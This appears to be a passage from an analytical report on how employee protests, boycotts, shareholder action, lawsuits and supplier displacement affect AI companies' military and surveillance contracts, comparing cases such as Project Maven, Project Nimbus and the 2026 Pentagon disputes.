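These votes could cost AI companies a great deal if they delay new computing capacity, and a refused permit, unlike a petition, is binding on a developer. But they do not restrict how anyone may use a model. If a town refuses a data centre, the company can serve the same army or police force from a data centre in another state. A general shortage of computing power might even give government customers priority, because they can pay more than students or small charities.

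### Secret uses and few customers

Outsiders have the least influence over a product that a few agencies use in secret. Palantir, for example, has no mass consumer base that could boycott it. The largest Dutch pension fund, ABP, has sold its Palantir shares, but other investors bought them and the company's contracts continued.

Secrecy hinders shareholders, as do founders' votes. Palantir says its confidentiality agreements prevent it from producing the human rights assessment. Its critics answer that it could describe how it checks for abuse without revealing protected details. In February 2026 the New York City Comptroller, who advises the city's public pension funds, made a similar request in *Letter to Palantir Technologies Requesting Third-Party Human Rights Risk Assessment*, asking the company to disclose only non-proprietary findings about its immigration work.

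Secrecy can end a court case before a judge considers whether the use was lawful. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a surveillance law because they believed the government was probably intercepting their calls. The Supreme Court dismissed the case by five votes to four because the challengers could not prove it. The government can also ask a judge to exclude evidence that would reveal state secrets. Suppliers can also avoid liability under a 1988 Supreme Court decision, which generally protects military contractors from claims over design defects if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. This defence might not cover a general-purpose model, because its supplier designed it for everyone.

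Even a clear ban is hard to enforce if nobody outside the police can see a breach. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco had asked neighbouring forces to run facial-recognition searches for them. In 2025 it found that police in New Orleans had received live alerts from a private network of face-scanning cameras, despite the city's restrictions.

Some governments require public agencies to disclose their use of AI or surveillance technology. Several American cities require police to get the city council's approval, in public, before buying surveillance technology. US federal agencies publish lists of their AI uses, and in January 2024 one of these lists revealed that the FBI was starting a project with Amazon's Rekognition. The intelligence agencies are exempt, and the Pentagon does not have to list its individual uses.

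## Measured effects

It helps to separate four outcomes of a campaign: whether the company changes its decision, whether the change lasts, whether the disputed use of AI stops, and whether the wider rules change. Campaigners usually count a campaign as a success when the company gives in, but the company may reverse its decision a few years later, or a competitor may take over the work.

A company's decision is the easiest effect to observe, because it normally comes with a date and a public statement. Ending the use matters most, since a person whose phone calls an army has recorded gains little if the recordings move to another company's servers. But outsiders can rarely check whether the use has ended, because they would have to know what the customer did after the supplier left. New rules, such as a law or a purchasing policy, matter mainly because they can stop a use at every supplier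 at once.

### Ten cases compared

| Case | Demand | Channel | Result | Did it last? | Did another supplier step in? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | End Google's work on drone video | Petition, resignations, press | Google did not renew the contract | Partly; Google took on classified military work in 2026 | Yes, Palantir and others |
| Censored search for China, 2018 | Stop the project | Staff letter, politicians, human rights groups | Google ended it | Yes, as far as outsiders know | Baidu and Microsoft's Bing already offered censored search |
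| Police facial recognition, 2020 | Stop sales to American police | Research, staff letters, street protests | IBM, Amazon and Microsoft restricted sales | Mostly | Yes, Clearview and other specialists |
| Project Nimbus, since 2021 | End the contract with Israel | Letters, sit-ins, a shareholder proposal | No change | – | Google and Amazon both still supply it |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | Bring the model back | Customer complaints | OpenAI restored it within a week | About six months | – |
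| Unit 8200, 2025 | End Microsoft's work for the Israeli military | Staff protests, press | Microsoft cut off some services to one unit | No reversal is public | Perhaps; sources told The Guardian that the unit planned to move its data to Amazon |
| Anthropic's red lines, 2026 | Keep two limits on military use | Refusal by the company's leaders, lawsuits | Anthropic kept the limits and the Pentagon excluded it | Yes, so far | Yes, OpenAI, xAI and Google |
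| OpenAI's Pentagon agreement, 2026 | Close the gap on purchased data | Boycott, staff protests, expert criticism | A stronger surveillance clause | No later weakening is public | Google accepted looser terms |
| Google's classified contract, 2026 | Refuse the deal | Open letter, private lobbying, resignations | No change | – | OpenAI and xAI had already agreed |
| DeepMind union, since 2025 | Recognition and limits on military work | Union organising | No decision yet | – | – |

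The company changed course in six of these cases, but that count can't be read as a success rate because some of the cases are famous only because the campaigners won. There is no public evidence that pressure on the supplier ended the use itself in any of the cases about armies or police.

Most of the companies that gave in to pressure lost little by doing so. Maven was a $9 million contract when Google's staff first objected to it, and police facial recognition was a tiny business. *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) cites a rule from the labour organiser Jane McAlevey: "High concession costs require high power." These victories are therefore a poor guide to what the same pressure would achieve against a contract the company badly wants.

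Google pulled back from military work in 2018, then returned to it in stages. According to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*, Google won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract, removed the weapons pledge from its principles, supplied Gemini to three million Pentagon personnel and then began negotiating over classified networks. Google never formally reversed its decision on Maven, so someone who checked only whether it had rejoined that project would have missed the change.

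The wider rules have changed less. The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020. Its advisers began work on them after the Maven protests, which may have contributed. The principles call for AI to be reliable and traceable, among other things, but do not ban any particular use. In April 2026 Axios reported that Congress was far from passing limits of its own.

### Counting protests

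Most quantitative research on activism by technology workers relies on news reports. Several studies draw on an archive kept by Collective Action in Tech, which describes itself as an organising and research project for building "a counter-power" to the industry. Its founders searched a news database for articles in which words like "employee" appeared near words like "petition" or "strike". By 2022 the archive held 506 actions, the earliest from 1969.

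Boag and colleagues found 150 separate actions in the 139 entries tagged "ethics". Almost half (73) were letters and petitions, 13 were rallies or similar assemblies, and 11 were protest strikes. So the most common kind of documented protest is also one of the least demanding for participants. The researchers did not calculate how often these actions worked, and they chose the three campaigns they described in detail because all three had succeeded.

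The archive also overrepresents office workers. About half the entries on white-collar workers have the ethics tag, compared with 9% of those on blue-collar workers. Boag and colleagues warn that the archive may be incomplete because it relies mainly on English-language news.

Even within the archive, a few actions get much of the attention. *What Tech Workers Talk about When They Talk about Collective Action* (Anonymous and Chau, 2023) matched 477 actions with discussions on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. The ten most discussed actions, all in the United States, drew 47% of the 58,984 comments, or about 2,800 each. The other 467 actions averaged 67. People who judge activism by the campaigns they remember are relying on a small and unusual group.

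Even fewer actions concerned military uses. Of the 153 actions that Abdalla counted at Google and Microsoft, 22 concerned Palestine or opposition to war, and more than two-thirds of those 22 concerned Palestine. Complaints about pay, benefits and employment status were almost twice as common as the two categories combined. It would be hard to draw reliable statistical conclusions about military contracts from so few cases, several of which probably belong to the same campaigns.

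### From concern to protest

News archives omit people who object to their work but never protest. For *It's About Power* (2023), David Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21, on five continents, about ethical concerns the engineers had identified themselves. The concerns ranged from ordinary bugs to military work and surveillance, and some were about whether an industry should exist.

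Even engineers in fairly strong positions often lacked the power to resolve their concerns. Some could not risk losing their income or their right to live in the country, and companies rewarded other priorities. Widder and colleagues conclude that engineers need more collective power to act on ethical problems, not just training to notice them. The study suggests that engineers' silence is weak evidence of consent, but it cannot show what proportion of all engineers have concerns, because those who do are more likely to take part.

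In *Unlikely Organizers*, Tan, Luka and Mazo (2025) used regression analysis to examine how social activism, such as protests over a harmful product, affects labour activism over pay and conditions. They found that social activism at an American technology company made labour activism there more likely six months to a year later. They suggest that protesting together creates solidarity among employees and brings them into conflict with management, which leads them to organise as workers.

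The time lag makes it less likely that the labour disputes caused the earlier protests. But it does not rule out a common cause, such as arrogant managers who provoke both kinds of dispute, or reporters who watch some companies more closely than others. The result also covers only whether workers organise, not whether anyone stops using the product. A petition that fails to end a contract might still help create a union that can make demands later. DeepMind's union drive loosely fits this pattern, since it grew out of anger over weapons policy, but the union has not yet won recognition.

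### Share prices and boycotts

Research on protests by outsiders offers firmer numbers, though much of it is old. In 2007 the sociologists Brayden King and Sarah Soule published a study of protests against American companies between 1962 and 1990, using reports in The New York Times. They compared each company's share price with the price expected from the movement of the whole market. If a share falls by 1.2% on a day when the expected fall was 0.5%, the difference, called the abnormal return, is −0.7 percentage points.

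King and Soule found that protests lowered share prices by roughly 0.4% to 1%. The effect was larger when protests concerned workers or consumers and when they attracted more press coverage. It was smaller for companies that the press had already covered heavily, perhaps because investors had other information about them.

A staff protest at Google would not necessarily have the same effect, because the press writes about Google every day and investors may like its Pentagon contract. Comparable estimates are hard to find for protests by employees over their company's choice of customers.

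One protest is not enough to show whether protests affect a company's returns. If a company's abnormal returns typically vary by 1.5 percentage points a day for unrelated reasons, a fall of 0.7 points after a protest could easily be chance. Averaging across 100 independent protests would reduce this noise to 0.15 points, so an average fall of 0.7 points would stand out clearly.

In a second study, published in 2008, King examined boycotts of American companies between 1990 and 2005. Most targets conceded nothing. A company was more likely to give in if its reputation had already been declining and if the boycott received a lot of press coverage. Fear of such coverage may help to explain why OpenAI strengthened its surveillance clause within days.

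### Displacement

Displacement occurs when one supplier refuses a use and another supplies it instead. A simple formula takes account of it:

net effect = *P* × *N*,

where *P* is the chance that pressure changes the company's decision, and *N* is the chance that nobody else then supplies the use.

The following numbers are invented. A campaign against one company has a 30% chance of success, but competitors are eager to take the company's place, so *N*, the chance that a successful campaign prevents the use, is only 5%. The campaign's overall chance of preventing the use is 1.5%. A campaign for a law that binds every supplier has only a 4% chance of success, but its *N* is 80%, rather than 100%, because a few suppliers or agencies might evade the law. This campaign is much less likely to succeed, but its overall chance of preventing the use is 3.2%, more than twice as high.

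The comparison changes when delay is counted. Suppose the use would otherwise last five years and a replacement supplier needs six months to start. On average, the campaign against the company prevents 0.9 months of use by stopping it outright (1.5% of 60 months) and 1.7 months by delaying it (30% × 95% × 6 months). The total is 2.6 months, compared with about 2.0 for the campaign for a law. The campaign for a law prevents more use only if a replacement takes less than about 3.7 months, so it helps to find out how quickly a customer could switch suppliers.

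*The Future of Tech Labor* (2025) reports that most organising by technology workers still happens locally or at a single company. The employees who opposed Google's classified deal argued that only rejecting it would prevent the misuse of Google's AI, Tom's Hardware reported. They may have been right about Google's AI, but the Pentagon could already use models from OpenAI and xAI for similar work. Nolan adds that Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon have accepted comparable terms.

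Even a refusal by every large company might not stop a customer, who can also run a model whose weights are public. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the US government's review process for new models exempts open ones, although an industry executive warned that they could be just as dangerous as closed ones.

### Maven after Google

Maven is the clearest real case of displacement. After Google's work ended in March 2019, Palantir took over much of the project. ECS Federal, the contractor through which Google had worked, continued to integrate the AI. The project's funding rose from $70 million at the start to $221 million in the 2020 budget year, the first to begin after Google left. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on its contract for the Maven Smart System from $480 million to $1.3 billion.

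The employees persuaded Google to leave the project, but they did not stop the military from using AI to find targets. Image recognition reportedly raised the number of targets the project's software could handle from fewer than 100 a day to about 1,000, and language models raised it to 5,000. By 2026 American forces were using the software in the war in Iran.

It is harder to say whether Google's departure slowed Project Maven. Google gave nine months' notice and had told staff it was supplying open-source software that the Pentagon could keep. Both facts suggest that any delay was short. But no public estimate compares Maven's progress with what it would have been had Google stayed, so the delay could have ranged from negligible to a year or more.

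Replacing Claude in 2026 looks more difficult. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) describes how defence leaders realised that they depended on Anthropic and might lose access to its model. President Trump gave the Pentagon up to six months to phase Claude out, so officials evidently did not expect to replace it immediately. Moving to another model also costs money and takes up the time of engineers with security clearances.

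A delay can be worthwhile even if the use eventually goes ahead, because lawmakers have more time to act and a model that is too unreliable for a weapon today may improve. A higher cost may lead the customer to drop the least useful applications.

When a more careful supplier refuses and a less accurate model replaces its own, the effect depends partly on whether analysts keep using the system. Fewer people may die if the analysts abandon it, but if they keep using it, more of the people they kill may be civilians. The replacement can also come with weaker limits, in which case the refusal could leave the public worse off unless it also leads other suppliers to demand better terms.

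### Deterrence of buyers and sellers

Pressure can also affect contracts before they are signed. A customer may avoid a supplier whose staff might force it to pull out, and a supplier may choose not to bid for work that would anger its staff.

The best evidence about customers is the New York Times report of March 2026 on Pentagon officials' doubts about Google. This evidence is unusual because the officials had no obvious reason to flatter the protesters. But officials can have doubts without acting on them. On 10 March, the day after Google and OpenAI employees filed their court brief, Bloomberg Government's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026) reported that Google was introducing AI agents across the Pentagon's workforce. Emil Michael said that classified and top-secret networks would come later, and that the two sides were already talking.

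News of the classified agreement broke within seven weeks. Even if the officials' doubts explained the whole two-month gap between OpenAI's agreement and Google's, the Pentagon could use OpenAI's models in the meantime. The deterrence probably delayed Google somewhat but had very little effect on the military.

There is also some evidence that staff deter companies from taking military work. Nolan writes that the Maven protest made Google wary of any project for the American defence industry. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (February 2026) suggested that AI companies might fear similar revolts if they accepted the Pentagon's terms. Such fear could have a large effect that a list of protests would miss, because there is no contract to protest against when a company decides not to bid.

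A successful protest may make the next one harder to win, because customers can respond by making it difficult for suppliers to leave, as the Nimbus contract reportedly does. They can also sign up several suppliers, as the Pentagon has done, so that no single company's staff can hold up their work.

The government's power to deter is probably stronger at present. Seventeen former officials from both parties warned in a brief that the ruling against Anthropic would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*).

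### Several causes at once

The public record may understate the influence of employees who work through ordinary channels, because their successes can go unreported. If an engineer persuades a manager not to bid for a contract, neither has much reason to tell a journalist. Outsiders know about the ethics review that preceded Google's withdrawal from the drone competition only because Bloomberg saw internal records, and nobody knows how many similar decisions have stayed private.

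Effects are hard to measure in well-known cases because too much happens at once. Besides the petition and the leaks about Maven, Boag and colleagues describe how nine influential Google engineers refused a request from managers to build an "air gap", which would physically separate government data from other customers' data. Google needed this to compete for secure contracts, but it did not want to alienate the engineers or go around them.

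The Google employees' refusal may have mattered more than the thousands of signatures on the petition, or it may have worked only because thousands of colleagues agreed with them. If either the petition or the refusal would have been enough by itself, Google would have made the same decision without the other, even though staff pressure as a whole was decisive. Diane Greene admitted that the backlash drove the decision, but her admission does not distinguish between the effects of the petition and the refusal.

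The campaign against a registry of Muslims in the United States shows how easily people can overestimate the effect of pressure. In December 2016, after Donald Trump's first election victory, technology workers launched the Never Again pledge, in which 2,843 of them promised not to help build databases that targeted people by religion or national origin. Twitter had been the only large technology company to oppose a registry publicly, but nine others then made similar commitments. The administration never built a registry, and Boag and colleagues count the campaign as a success.

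The pledge probably influenced the companies, since they spoke out so soon afterwards. Its effect on the government is much less certain. The outgoing Obama administration abolished the rules of an earlier registration programme that same month, the proposed database faced strong legal objections, and the government did not need Twitter or Apple to build it. The new administration might have dropped the plan anyway.

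Participants' own accounts also need care, because activists want to believe that their risks were worthwhile. The current and former employees who rated tactics for Abdalla tended to rate riskier ones as having more impact and put legal and official complaints near the bottom. Yet OpenAI introduced parental controls a month after a family sued it, and Anthropic won most of its protection from the government's measures through a lawsuit. Companies have the opposite bias, because admitting that a protest worked would encourage another.

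Alex Turner's account of his campaign at Google, *Why I left Google DeepMind*, is more useful than most because it reports failures. Turner writes that he asked many respected people to act and nearly all declined. One well-known researcher agreed on stage to seek a public statement and a poll from his organisation, but Turner says neither appeared. Campaigners seldom record such failures, so it is hard to know how many attempts fail for each one that succeeds.

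Comparing similar companies provides limited evidence of what influences them. Staff at OpenAI and Google signed the same open letter in February 2026, and both companies later accepted military work on broad terms. OpenAI improved its surveillance clause after the public backlash, while Google's reported terms have not changed. OpenAI had published some of its clauses and faced a consumer boycott, whereas Google's contract was classified and attracted less attention. This suggests that publishing the clauses and pressure from customers contributed to OpenAI's change. But the companies also differ in size and in their dependence on one product, and by April the Pentagon had less need to compromise because it had already signed with Google's rivals.
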